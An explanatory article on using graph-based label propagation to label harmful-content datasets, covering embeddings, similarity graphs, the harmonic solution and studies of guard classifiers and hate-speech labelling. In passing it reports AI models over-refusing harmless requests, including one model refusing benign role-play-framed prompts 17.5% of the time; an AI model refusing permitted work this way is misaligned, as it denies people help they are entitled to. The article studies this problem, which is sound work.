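# Graph-based label propagation for annotating harmful content, and how it copes with adversarial prompts

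## Why harmful-content datasets are labelled from a few expert judgements

Label propagation is a way to label a large dataset when experts have labelled only a few of its items. An algorithm links each item to the items most similar to it, then infers the missing labels by assuming that similar items deserve the same one. Companies and researchers who build AI systems need many such labels to distinguish harmful text, images and video from harmless material. Few people can supply these labels reliably, so it is useful to extend a small number of expert judgements to a whole dataset. The method can fail when two requests look almost alike but only one is dangerous, and people who attack AI systems write requests with that in mind.

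### What the labels are for

The most direct use of a harmful-content dataset is to train a guard classifier, a model that judges whether a prompt (the text a user sends to an AI system) or a response (the text that comes back) is harmful. Developers run it beside the main model and block or flag whatever it judges harmful. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained one for finance, medicine and law on 56,653 labelled samples. Leaving out the specialist samples lowered the classifier's F1 score on specialist prompts from 93.3% to 85.3%. Both missed harms and false alarms reduce this score.

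Developers also filter the text used for a language model's initial training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that most leading laboratories do this in some basic form. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, training a classifier to mark medical words and removing those words from the training text. Their largest filtered model was so poor at medical text that a model trained on unfiltered text could match it with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a similar experiment on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, in which the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining.

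Wrong labels can undo some of this. Rathi and Radford cite earlier findings that a model may learn from just a few mislabelled examples. They also found that lowering the classifier's threshold partly remedies the problem by catching more harmful text, though it also discards harmless text.

Developers also use labels to teach a model when to refuse, by pairing harmful requests with refusals and mixing the pairs into the training examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites work in which refusal pairs made up about 5% of the examples and the model then answered about 95% of toxic prompts safely. This training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Harmful requests contain many innocent phrases, and *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces needless refusals to models that have learned to react to those phrases too. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, illustrate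 the problem with "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?" A dataset for teaching refusal therefore also needs reliable labels on harmless requests, especially those that sound harmful.

The same classifier can be used for several tasks. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, lists cleaning training data, picking out adversarial prompts for new datasets and monitoring logs of a model's output. A systematic mistake in the original labels can therefore affect all of these uses.

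### Why expert labels are scarce

Judgements from people who know both the subject and the policy, meaning the written rules on what counts as harmful, are hard to get, though human labels in general are not rare. The BeaverTails dataset, as *Every Sample Counts* (2026) describes it, holds 330,000 human-annotated prompt-response pairs in 14 safety categories.

In *MetaHarm*, Jo and Wojcieszak (2025) give the most detailed account of the labour involved. They collected 60,906 YouTube videos that might be harmful and had ten "domain experts" label 19,422 of them, which took four months. The experts were students of communication and digital media, trained at length in a taxonomy of six kinds of harm. Only one expert labelled each video in most cases. Cheaper crowdworkers labelled the same videos but were not an adequate substitute, as their agreement with one another was 0.21 on a scale where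 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The need for subject knowledge further limits who can label the data. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's assumed value that allows for risk, so a request for ways to obscure haircuts is a request for help in misleading someone. An annotator who didn't know the term would label the request harmless. Choi and colleagues built their dataset around such terms, and several of them had worked in banking, so they could check the labels of the 964 financial items in their test set. They lacked the resources to do the same for the medical and legal items. Specialists therefore reviewed fewer than 2% of the dataset's 58,928 samples, and language models supplied the category labels for the rest.

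Annotators who lack relevant knowledge can also label harmless content as harmful. Participants in a workshop described in *Queering the Audits* (2026) gave drag performances and discussions of queer health as examples of material that annotators unfamiliar with queer culture mark as harmful. Only four people took part in that exercise, so it illustrates this kind of error but doesn't show how common it is.

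The material itself may also harm the people who label it. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 content moderators at one company and found moderate to severe psychological distress in 24.4% of them. Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored between four and five points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less often. A survey taken at one moment cannot prove that the content caused the distress. But the company employs only about 200 moderators, so it is unlikely that mainly the unhappy ones replied. *Locating Risk* (2025) counts annotators among the workers who face such risks.

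The burden may be heavier for adversarial material. Much of it comes from red-teamers, who test a model by playing a malicious user. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) argue that writing harmful exchanges can injure people in ways that looking at them does not. They base this largely on parallels with other occupations, such as acting and conflict photography.

Harmful content is rare, which makes labelling more expensive because an expert who labels items at random will spend most of the day on harmless ones. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), who work on advertising at Google, list both the scarcity of offensive examples and the expense of human labelling as obstacles to their work.

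### Prompt, response or both

Labelling harmful content requires first deciding whether the label describes the prompt or the whole exchange. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. The prompt asks for something harmful, but if the model declines and offers help with the user's own network, the exchange as a whole is safe.

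A prompt's label often differs from the labels on the responses to it. Mishra and colleagues put about 6,000 prompts to seven models and compared the label on each prompt with the label on each response. The two agreed in 50.46% of 41,944 cases. Part of the disagreement comes from definitions, because two of the four prompt collections mark prompt injections (attempts to override a system's instructions), which need not ask for anything dangerous. But the models also differed from one another. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all seven, so a label on the prompt alone could not have predicted which models would fail.

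*GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard classifier trained on separate human labels for prompt safety, response safety and whether the model refused. Kumar and colleagues deal instead with advertisements and search queries that are offensive only in combination.

Annotators for *Paved with True Intents* (2026) saw only the prompt and chose among four grades, from completely safe to completely harmful, with two uncertain grades between. The researchers then reduced the four grades to two, so the labels an algorithm uses no longer show whether the annotator was uncertain.

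### From a few labels to a whole dataset

Five prompts are enough to show how propagation works:

1. "How does a door lock work?"
2. "What are the parts of a door lock called?"
3. "I'm locked out of my flat. How do I get in without a key?"
4. "My neighbour is away. How do I get into her flat without a key?"
5. "Should I take antihistamines with food?"

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text or image so that similarity can be computed as closeness. Suppose the model places prompts 1 and 2 close together, prompts 3 and 4 close together, and prompt 5 far from all of them. A similarity graph represents this as a network whose nodes are the items and whose edges join similar items, with heavier weights for closer matches. If an expert labels prompt 1 benign and prompt 4 harmful, these two become seeds, the expert-labelled items from which labels spread to the rest.

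The expert labels can spread because of the smoothness assumption, which holds that items joined by heavy edges usually have the same label. *Mathematical Foundations of Graph-Based Bayesian Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) adopts it, remarking from experience that applications often satisfy it, though this isn't guaranteed. The assumption works for prompt 2, which is labelled benign because of its heavy edge to prompt 1, without the expert having to read it. Prompt 5 has only weak links to either seed, so its inferred label means little. The assumption fails for prompt 3, which comes from a person locked out of their own flat. Its nearest neighbour is the request to enter someone else's home, so it is labelled "harmful".

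In 2003 Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, gave the method its harmonic form, in which every unlabelled item takes the weighted average of its neighbours' scores. Song, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*, divide methods of this family into two steps, building the graph and inferring the labels. A team that labels harmful content needs a few more around them:

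1. Embed every item. If the experts are to label exchanges, the embedding has to cover prompt and response together, since the Wi-Fi question alone has the same position whatever the model replied.
2. Build the similarity graph from the embeddings.
3. Choose a small set of items and ask experts to label them. These are the seeds.
4. Propagate. The algorithm holds the seeds at their expert labels and gives every other item a harm score between 0 (benign) and 1 (harmful).
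5. Check a sample of the inferred labels against fresh expert judgements.
6. Train a guard classifier on the labelled dataset.

The last step is needed because most graph-based methods, as Song and colleagues explain, label only the items already in the graph, so labelling new prompts requires a classifier.

Moderation teams and researchers already use similar pipelines. At Google, Qiao et al. (2024) spread labels through a graph from images known to break advertising policy to find more candidates for review. *Text2Graph* (2025) describes a general pipeline that turns texts into a graph, labels a sample with a language model and uses a neural network to extend the labels to the rest. *Form Without Function* (2026) applies the same idea without a graph. It starts from 44,376 annotated posts on a social network for AI agents and gives each remaining post the toxicity level of the nearest cluster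 of labelled posts.

### When lookalikes deserve opposite labels

An adversarial prompt is one written to make a model or a safety classifier misjudge it, usually so that a harmful request passes as an ordinary one. The term describes how the request is presented, so the request itself can be harmless. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a collection of harmless requests wrapped in the role-play openings and hypothetical framings typical of attacks. One mid-sized model still refused them 17.5% of the time.

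A benign lookalike is a harmless prompt that shares the topic or wording of a harmful one, whether or not anyone intended the resemblance. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) sorts such prompts into 18 types, including words with two meanings, violent verbs aimed at harmless targets, and sensitive terms in a legitimate professional setting. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of "kill" in the sense of ending a computer process. Its guard classifier wrongly flagged only 4.80% of the benign prompts in the XSTest test set, which contain alarming words, so the text of a lookalike often contains enough information to determine its label. However, label propagation relies on distances between embeddings, and a difference that determines the label may barely change the distance.

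Safety datasets deliberately include many pairs of similar prompts in which one is harmful and the other benign. *Membrane* (2026) describes this pairing as the established method for testing whether a system refuses too much, and adds new benign prompts written to match the topic and style of harmful requests. Choi and colleagues likewise generated harmful and benign prompts from the same kinds of technical vocabulary. Such pairs help train a classifier, which has to learn where the boundary runs, but they are close to a worst case for label propagation, which assumes that neighbouring prompts share a label.

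Opposite-label near-duplicates are two items that the embedding places very close together but whose correct labels differ. In a real graph, each also has many other neighbours, some of them seeds, and the label that propagation gives an unlabelled item depends on how all those weights balance. The item may therefore not take its near-duplicate's label, even though the lock prompts suggest it would. No published study appears to have run harmonic propagation on adversarial prompts, so its effect on these pairs has to be inferred from the mathematics of the method and from experiments on how embeddings and classifiers handle lookalikes.

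## Building the similarity graph from text embeddings

In label propagation, two prompts can affect each other's labels only if a chain of edges connects them, and the weights on those edges determine how much. To build the graph, a team chooses an embedding model, a way to measure distance, a rule for which items to join, and a formula that turns distance into weight. In the methods that Song and colleagues call unsupervised, none of these choices uses the expert labels, so the graph may group items by something other than harm.

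### Measuring the distance between two texts

The numbers in an embedding, often several hundred, are the coordinates of a point. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between them, measured from the origin, and is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance often give the same nearest neighbours, because many systems scale every embedding to length 1. For these embeddings, d² = 2(1 − c), where d is the Euclidean distance and c is the cosine similarity, so a higher cosine always means a shorter distance. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a distance of 0.14, and a cosine of 0 to a distance of 1.41.

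### Choosing which items to join

Suppose the two requests to get into a flat without a key are 0.3 apart, the question about how a lock works is 0.6 from both, and the question about antihistamines is 1.2 from everything else. A threshold graph joins every pair closer than a fixed distance. A threshold of 0.5 joins the two requests and leaves both questions without edges. A k-nearest-neighbour graph joins each item to its k closest items, however far away they are, so even the antihistamine question gets edges.

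*A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) recommends the k-nearest-neighbour graph as the first choice for spectral clustering, which also starts from a similarity graph. A single distance threshold works badly when some regions of a collection are crowded and others sparse, because a distance large enough to connect the sparse regions joins nearly everything in the crowded ones. A collection of harmful prompts can easily be this uneven, for example when thousands of prompts come from one template and others are one of a kind.

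Nearest-neighbour relations can run one way, so the lock question may be among the antihistamine question's nearest items without the reverse being true. The usual graph keeps an edge if either item is among the other's k nearest, so some items can collect far more than k edges. Song and colleagues cite an argument that such hubs can make the inferred labels less accurate. The cited work's solution is a mutual graph, which keeps an edge only if each item is among the other's k nearest. A mutual graph has fewer edges and can leave items disconnected, so the method also adds a spanning tree, a minimal set of edges that connects every item.

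If k is too small, the graph breaks into separate pieces. Labels cannot cross between pieces, so a piece without a seed receives no information. Any harm score shared by all the items in that piece would satisfy the averaging rule, so the score the software returns comes from its default settings rather than from an expert. If k is too large, edges join items that have little in common, and in the extreme case every item is a neighbour of every other.

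Mathematical results on random samples suggest setting k, the number of neighbours each item is joined to, near the natural logarithm of the number of items, which is about 14 for a million. These results assume that the items come from one connected region and that their number grows without limit, and von Luxburg warns that they give little help with a real dataset. It is safer to build the graph, count its disconnected pieces and confirm that each one contains a seed. The *Text2Graph* pipeline avoids disconnected pieces by default because it uses a spanning tree, which links all the texts. Joining each text to its five nearest neighbours instead did not significantly improve accuracy, possibly because that graph can split into separate pieces.

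### Turning distance into weight

The standard formula for the weight of an edge is the Gaussian kernel, w = exp(−d²/σ²). The weight is 1 when two items coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls, as the distances between the example prompts show:

| Distance | Weight at σ = 0.2 | Weight at σ = 0.5 | Weight at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (between the two flat requests) | 0.105 | 0.698 | 0.978 |
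| 0.6 (flat request to lock question) | 0.0001 | 0.237 | 0.914 |
| 1.2 (any prompt to antihistamine question) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.003 | 0.698 |

Each unlabelled item's score is a weighted average of its neighbours' scores, so the ratio between weights matters more than their size. At σ = 0.5, the request to enter a neighbour's flat counts about three times as much as the lock question towards the score of the locked-out person's request. At σ = 0.2, it counts about 850 times as much, so the locked-out person's request in effect copies the label of its nearest neighbour. Longer edges have almost no weight at this bandwidth, so groups of items can become effectively isolated even though the graph is still connected.

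At σ = 2 the two neighbours have almost equal weight. If every item has an edge to every other and σ is very large, all unlabelled items receive nearly the same score, which is the fraction of seeds that are harmful, and the graph contributes nothing. Keeping only the k nearest neighbours limits this effect, since distant items have no edge between them however large σ is.

A common rule sets σ near the average distance from an item to its k-th nearest neighbour. Von Luxburg describes this and similar rules as ad hoc and reports that results can be quite sensitive to the choice. Von Luxburg also writes the kernel with 2σ² where the formula above has σ², so her σ values must be multiplied by √2 for use here.

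### Finding neighbours among millions of items

A million items form about 500 billion pairs. Keeping 15 neighbours for each item reduces the graph to at most 15 million edges, which an ordinary computer can store. Finding those neighbours is harder. An exact search compares every item with every other, so ten times as many items require a hundred times as many comparisons.

Approximate nearest-neighbour search skips most of these comparisons by looking only where close neighbours are likely to be. One common design divides the embeddings into cells, each around a central point. To find an item's neighbours, the program compares the item with the central points and searches only the few closest cells. With a million items in 1,000 equal cells, searching ten cells takes about 11,000 comparisons per item instead of a million. Another design links the embeddings into a network and finds an item's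 neighbours by moving repeatedly from one point to a linked point closer to the item.

Both designs miss some true neighbours, such as an item just across the border of a cell that the program did not search. Searching more cells finds more of these neighbours but takes longer. Missing edges can also split a graph that an exact search would have left connected, so the check for pieces without a seed should come after the search.

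### Why nearby texts may differ in harm

Distance between embeddings reflects the kinds of similarity the model learned, which seldom include harmfulness. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trace the problem to the training data. Most embedding models learn from search queries paired with relevant documents, or from sentences that paraphrase or imply one another. A model can do well on such pairs by matching words and topics, and it rarely has to infer a speaker's intent. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space* (2026) shows mathematically that if documents are mixtures of topics, each topic has a central point in the embedding space and the documents lie between these points.

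*Paved with True Intents* instructs a safety judge to distinguish prompts about a sensitive topic, which are usually safe, from prompts that promote or enable it. An embedding that groups prompts by topic tends to put both kinds in the same neighbourhood.

Experiments with other labels suggest that this matters for propagation. *Text2Graph* compared graph methods with a language model trained on the same small sample of labels. The graph methods generally matched or beat the trained model at identifying a text's topic. The trained model was better at telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, even when the graph method started from correct labels. These graph methods used a neural network to spread the labels, so the results are stronger evidence about what the graph contained than about harmonic propagation.

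Sun and colleagues compared text embeddings with simple word counts. On a test of implicit hate speech, which expresses hostility indirectly, word counts gave 59.6% accuracy and the best of 14 embedding models gave 67.1%. On a collection of posts labelled for social bias, the figures were 80.7% and 85.4%. The classifier in these tests could learn from labels which parts of the embedding mattered, whereas a similarity graph built on ordinary distance gives every direction in the embedding the same importance.

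### A direct test on hate speech

In *Label Propagation-Based Semi-Supervised Learning for Hate Speech Classification*, D'Sa, Illina and colleagues (2020) tested whether general-purpose embeddings are good enough for propagation, using two datasets of tweets sorted into three classes. The Founta dataset held 86,900 tweets, of which 63% were normal, 31% abusive and 6% hateful. The Davidson dataset held 24,700, of which 17% were normal, 77% abusive and 6% hateful. Its share of abusive tweets is high because its creators gathered tweets by searching for words from a hate speech lexicon.

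The researchers reserved 40% of each dataset for validation and testing. Of the rest, they kept the labels of one tweet in five and hid the others, so at most 12% of each dataset served as seeds. Further runs used only a fraction of those seeds. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a general-purpose embedding model, turned each tweet into 512 numbers. The researchers then built a graph linking each tweet to its 80 nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance, and let the labels spread for at most four rounds. They chose both numbers using the validation set. Finally, they trained a small neural network on the seeds and the newly labelled tweets, and compared it with the same network trained on the seeds alone.

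Adding the propagated labels lowered the classifier's macro F1 on both datasets. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the three classes, so the rare hateful class counts as much as the others. The propagated labels evidently contained so many errors that discarding the unlabelled tweets would have been better.

To find out why, D'Sa and colleagues computed average distances between tweets in the Founta training set, using the correct labels of all of them:

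| Pairs of tweets | Universal Sentence Encoder | First layer of trained network | Second layer of trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | 1.33 | 0.89 | 1.48 |
| Both abusive | 1.26 | 0.81 | 1.43 |
| Both hateful | 1.25 | 0.87 | 1.63 |
| Normal and abusive | 1.33 | 1.17 | 2.72 |
| Normal and hateful | 1.33 | 1.14 | 2.39 |
| Abusive and hateful | 1.33 | 1.14 | 2.99 |

In the original embedding, two hateful tweets were on average almost as far apart as a hateful tweet and a normal one. This doesn't prove that the graph's edges joined the wrong tweets, because the averages cover all pairs, while the graph uses only each tweet's 80 nearest neighbours. Classes can form many small, pure clusters even when the average distances within and between them are equal. The fall in F1 is stronger evidence that the tweets did not form such clusters here.

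The other two columns show the results of the researchers' remedy, which was to train the small network on the seeds, pass every tweet through it, and use the 50 numbers from one of its inner layers as a new embedding. Tweets in the same class were now clearly closer together than tweets in different classes, although four fifths of the tweets had not been used in training. Propagation on the new embeddings beat the network trained on seeds alone when there were few seeds, and roughly matched it when there were many.

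In *Expanding the training data for neural network based hate speech classification* (D'Sa, 2022), propagation on the new embeddings raised macro F1 from 33.0 to 48.3 with the smallest seed set from the Davidson data, about 150 labelled tweets. When the task was only to separate normal tweets from the rest, the score rose from 50.7 to 71.8. On the Founta data, propagation brought no gain on this two-class task with the smallest seed set, which had about 500 tweets. The network already did well with those.

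The experiment stops after four rounds, so a label can travel along at most four edges, whereas harmonic propagation lets influence spread through the whole graph. The choice of 80 neighbours may also have hurt the smallest class, hateful tweets. If neighbours were random with respect to the label, fewer than five of a hateful tweet's 80 neighbours would be hateful.

### What newer embedding models change

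Newer models capture more of what a text implies, though the improvement varies by task. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, a Sentence-BERT model (a type introduced in 2019) averaged 64.8% across seven tests of implied meaning, and the best newer model averaged 75.2%. On implicit hate speech, the best result was only about six points above Sentence-BERT's 60.8%.

Simple distances between embeddings can now help separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a system that classifies Arabic prompts as safe or unsafe using OpenAI embeddings. It measures the average distance from a new prompt to the five nearest known unsafe prompts. The system reached a macro F1 of 0.845 on test prompts that differed somewhat from the training data. A similarity graph relies on the same kind of distance, so the poor result with the Universal Sentence Encoder need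 not recur with a current model. But this system had a whole training set of unsafe examples, which makes the task much easier than starting from a few seeds.

*Reflex-Guard* (2026) makes the stronger claim that embeddings from BGE, a family of openly available models, capture a prompt's main intent. It reports precision above 0.93 for its best classifiers, meaning that more than 93% of the prompts they flagged were harmful. This supports using the embeddings as input to a trained classifier. It is weaker support for propagation, because *Reflex-Guard* requires only that the average harmful prompt be sufficiently far from the average benign one. Even when that is true, many individual prompts can have neighbours with the opposite label.

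Wording can still affect embedding similarity more than a decisive detail does. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) made two versions of each of 8,327 texts, a near-copy with one fact changed and a faithful rewrite in a different style. One near-copy changed a calculation about a magnesium surface to one about beryllium. A recent but small embedding model placed the altered copy closer to the original than the faithful rewrite in 99.58% of cases. The average cosine similarity to the original was 0.99 for the altered copies and 0.83 for the faithful rewrites. With a bandwidth of 0.5, the Gaussian kernel would turn these averages into weights of about 0.94 and 0.25.

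The rewrites were on average about five times as long as the originals, which explains part of the gap. But even among the quarter of rewrites that added the least length, the altered copy was closer on average. Retraining the embedding model on such examples raised the share of correct orderings from 0.42% to only 29.37%. Adeola tested facts, not harm, and larger models may do better. The result is still a warning for safety labels, since text about a person's own flat and text about a neighbour's can also differ by only a few words.

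### Measuring edge agreement before propagating

Neither a model's reputation nor its score on other tasks shows whether a particular graph is fit for propagation. Edge agreement measures this more directly. It is the share of the total edge weight that lies on edges between items with the same correct label:

edge agreement = (total weight of same-label edges) / (total weight of all edges)

A value of 1 means that the smoothness assumption holds on every edge. Graph researchers call this quantity edge homophily. *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification* (2022) defines it as a simple fraction of edges, and Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) note in *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* that it extends to weighted edges.

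A high value can mislead when harm is rare. Mironov and Prokhorenkova give the example of 100 items, 98 in one class and two in the other. Edges drawn at random would agree about 96% of the time, because nearly all of them join two items from the large class. A standard correction subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

adjusted agreement = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Here A is the edge agreement and E is the agreement that random edges would give. With two classes, E = p² + (1 − p)², where p is the harmful items' share of all edge weight, with each edge counted once for each of the two items it connects. The adjusted value is 0 for random edges and 1 for perfect agreement.

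Suppose that p is 5% and edge agreement is 95%. Chance alone would give 90.5%, so the adjusted agreement is only 0.47. In this graph, half of the edge weight attached to harmful items leads to benign ones, even though 95% of the total weight joins items with the same label. Mironov and Prokhorenkova show that removing an edge between different classes can sometimes lower the adjusted value when it should rise, and they propose an alternative that avoids this. It would be useful for a team labelling harmful content to report, alongside either measure, the share of harmful items' edge weight that leads to other harmful items.

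Measuring edge agreement requires correct labels at both ends of an edge, which randomly chosen seeds rarely provide. If 1% of items are seeds, only about one edge in 10,000 joins two seeds. A more efficient method is to sample edges at random, with probability proportional to weight, and ask experts to label both items. With 200 edges, an estimate near 90% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. If harm is rare, few of those edges will touch a harmful item, so the team should also sample edges that start from items already known to be harmful. The items labeled for these checks can then serve as seeds.

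## How the harmonic solution computes the missing labels

Zhu and colleagues give every unlabelled item a harm score, choosing the scores that change as little as possible across heavy edges while the seeds keep their expert labels. Only one set of scores meets this requirement, and a computer can find it by solving a set of linear equations.

### The energy of a set of scores

Let f_i be the harm score of item i, and let w_ij be the weight of the edge between items i and j, or zero if they have no edge. The energy measures how badly a set of scores fits the graph:

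E(f) = ½ Σ w_ij (f_i − f_j)²

The sum runs over all pairs i, j, so it counts each edge twice, and the factor of ½ corrects for this. Each edge therefore adds its weight times the squared difference between the scores at its two ends. At a bandwidth of 0.5, the edge between the two flat requests has weight 0.698, so giving one a score of 1 and the other a score of 0 adds 0.698 to the energy. The same difference across an edge of weight 0.003 adds only 0.003.

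Because the difference between neighboring values is squared, a gradual change incurs a smaller penalty than a sudden one. A drop from 1 to 0 across a single edge of weight 1 has a penalty of 1, while the same drop spread evenly over four such edges has a total penalty of 4 × 0.25² = 0.25.

The energy is zero whenever all items have the same score, so minimising it alone would produce a useless answer. Clamping prevents this by holding each seed at its expert label, 1 for harmful and 0 for benign, so only the scores of unlabelled items can vary.

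### From lowest energy to averaging

At the lowest energy, the derivative of E with respect to each unlabelled score is zero:

2 Σ_j w_ij (f_i − f_j) = 0

Rearranging this gives the averaging rule:

f_i = (Σ_j w_ij f_j) / d_i, where d_i = Σ_j w_ij

The number d_i is the item's degree, the total weight of its edges. Each unlabelled item's score is thus the weighted average of its neighbours' scores. Mathematicians call functions with this property harmonic.

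Suppose the request from the person locked out of their own flat has edges to only two items, both seeds: the harmful request to enter a neighbour's flat and the benign question about how a lock works. At a bandwidth of 0.5, the weights are 0.698 and 0.237, so the score is 0.698 / (0.698 + 0.237), or about 0.75. The score would be 0.999 at a bandwidth of 0.2 and 0.52 at a bandwidth of 2. The request is harmless, but its score is on the harmful side of 0.5 at all three bandwidths.

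### Solving for all the scores at once

Most unlabelled items have unlabelled neighbours, so their scores depend on one another and the equations need a joint solution. Let W be the table of all edge weights and D the table with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The graph Laplacian is the matrix

L = D − W

Multiplying L by the list of scores f gives Σ_j w_ij (f_i − f_j) for each item i, so the averaging rule means that Lf is zero at every unlabelled item. In terms of L, the energy is E(f) = fᵀLf.

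Now split the items into seeds and unlabelled items. The subscript L marks the seeds (the labelled items, not the Laplacian), the subscript U marks the unlabelled items, and y_L is the list of expert labels. The averaging rule becomes

(D_UU − W_UU) f_U = W_UL y_L

and its solution is

f_U = (D_UU − W_UU)⁻¹ W_UL y_L

For each unlabelled item, the product W_UL y_L gives the total weight of its edges to harmful seeds. The inverse matrix adds the indirect influence of seeds through other unlabelled items. Every score is therefore a weighted sum of expert labels, with influence weights H_ij that depend only on the graph and on which items are seeds.

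### Why the scores are unique and stay between 0 and 1

The equations have exactly one solution if every connected piece of the graph contains a seed. To see why, suppose an unlabelled item has the highest score in its piece. Its score is an average of its neighbours' scores, and none of those is higher, so they must all equal it. The same reasoning applies to the neighbours' neighbours, and so on along the edges as far as a seed. An unlabelled item can therefore never score higher than the highest seed in its piece or, by the same argument, lower than the lowest.

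These limits make the solution unique. If two sets of scores both solved the equations, their difference would also obey the averaging rule and would be 0 at every seed, so it would have to be 0 everywhere.

Zhu and colleagues state that every unlabelled score lies strictly between 0 and 1 unless all the scores are equal. This is slightly too strong, because an item whose only edge leads to a harmful seed scores exactly 1. Zhu's doctoral thesis, *Semi-Supervised Learning with Graphs* (2005), develops the method further and gives limits that include 0 and 1.

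### A chain of five items

Suppose A is a harmful seed, B is a benign seed, and three unlabelled items lie in a row between them (A–u1–u2–u3–B). If all four edges have weight 1, each unlabelled item's score is the average of its two neighbours' scores, so the scores fall in equal steps from 1 at A to 0 at B.

Now suppose that u2 and u3 are less alike, so that the edge between them has a weight of only 0.1:

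| | A | u1 | u2 | u3 | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| u2–u3 weight 0.1 | 1 | 0.923 | 0.846 | 0.077 | 0 |

Most of the fall from 1 to 0 now happens across the weak edge, where a large difference adds little energy. The evenly spaced scores would give an energy of 0.194, while the new scores give 0.077. With a cutoff of 0.5, u1 and u2 are labeled harmful and u3 is labeled benign. With equal weights, u2 lies exactly on the cutoff.

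The boundary between harmful and benign thus falls where similarity is weakest, which is right only if the correct labels also change there. If u2 were benign, the method would still give it a score of 0.846.

### Repeated averaging

Label propagation gets its name from a simple procedure that finds the same scores without inverting a matrix:

1. Replace every item's score with the weighted average of its neighbours' current scores.
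2. Reset the seeds to their expert labels.
3. Repeat until the scores stop changing.

If the unlabelled items in the equal-weight chain start at 0, their scores are 0.5, 0 and 0 after one round, and 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125 after four. After ten rounds, every score is within 0.016 of its final value. D'Sa and colleagues limited propagation to four rounds in their hate speech experiment. Stopping this chain at four rounds would make u2 look clearly benign, although its final score is 0.5.

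Zhu proves that the procedure reaches the harmonic solution from any starting scores. The proof assumes that every item has an edge to every other, so in each round at least a fixed share of each unlabelled item's score comes directly from seeds. In a nearest-neighbour graph, many items, such as u2, have no seed among their neighbours. The procedure still converges if every item has some path to a seed, but it may need many more rounds.

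### A random walk that stops at the first seed

An unlabelled item's harm score is also the probability that a random walk starting at that item reaches a harmful seed before it reaches any harmless one. At each step, the walk follows an edge chosen with probability proportional to its weight, and it ends at the first seed it reaches.

This follows from the walker's first step. The chance of ending at a harmful seed is the average of the chances from each neighbour, weighted by the probability of stepping there, which is the same averaging rule that the scores follow. The chance is 1 for a walk that starts at a harmful seed and 0 for one that starts at a benign seed, as clamping requires. Only one set of scores satisfies both the averaging rule and clamping, so these chances are the scores. In the chain with the weak edge, a walker at u2 has a 1 in 11 chance of stepping to u3 and otherwise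 returns to u1, so most walks from u2 end at A.

A score of 0.8 means that 80% of the walks from an item end at a harmful seed. The share of prompts with this score that are harmful may be different, because it depends on how well the graph matches the labels. When choosing which item to send to an expert next, Zhu explicitly assumes that the score is the probability of a label.

*Label Propagation and Quadratic Criterion* (Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, 2006) compares this walk with an earlier method by Szummer and Jaakkola in which every walk has the same number of steps. The accuracy of that method depends heavily on the number chosen. Harmonic propagation doesn't require choosing a number of steps, because each walk continues until it reaches a seed.

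### Voltages in a resistor network

An electrical circuit can produce the same harm scores. Each edge becomes a resistor whose conductance, the inverse of its resistance, equals the edge's weight. The harmful seeds connect to a 1-volt source and the benign seeds to ground. The voltage at each unlabelled item is its harm score.

This follows from two laws of physics. By Ohm's law, the current along an edge is w_ij (f_j − f_i). By Kirchhoff's law, the currents into any item not connected to the source or ground must add up to zero. Together, these laws give the averaging rule, and the energy E(f) is the heat the circuit gives off.

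In the chain with the weak edge, the resistances are 1, 1, 10 and 1, which add up to 13. The voltage therefore drops by 1/13 across each ordinary edge and by 10/13 across the weak one, which gives the scores 12/13, 11/13 and 1/13.

In the circuit, ten edges of weight 0.1 between the same two groups conduct as well as one edge of weight 1, so thousands of tiny weights can connect harmful and benign prompts strongly. Zhu found that nearest-neighbour graphs tended to give better accuracy than graphs joining every pair of items, and suspects that the combined effect of weak edges is the cause.

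Graph mincut, a related method, allows only the scores 0 and 1 and separates harmful from benign seeds by cutting the least total edge weight. In the equal-weight chain, cutting any one of the four edges removes the same weight, so four labellings are equally good. Harmonic scores avoid this tie because they can fall between 0 and 1, and the 0.5 at u2 correctly marks it as undecided.

### Turning scores into labels

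The obvious rule is to label an item harmful if its score is above 0.5. Zhu and colleagues found that on real data this rule often puts far too many items in one class, because the graph is only a rough guide to the labels. Their correction, class mass normalisation, uses an estimate q of the share of items that are harmful. It labels item i harmful if

q f_i / Σ f > (1 − q)(1 − f_i) / Σ (1 − f)

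where both sums run over the unlabelled items. In effect, the rule moves the cutoff. Suppose the average score is 0.3 but only 5% of the items are thought to be harmful. An item then needs a score above 0.89 to receive the harmful label.

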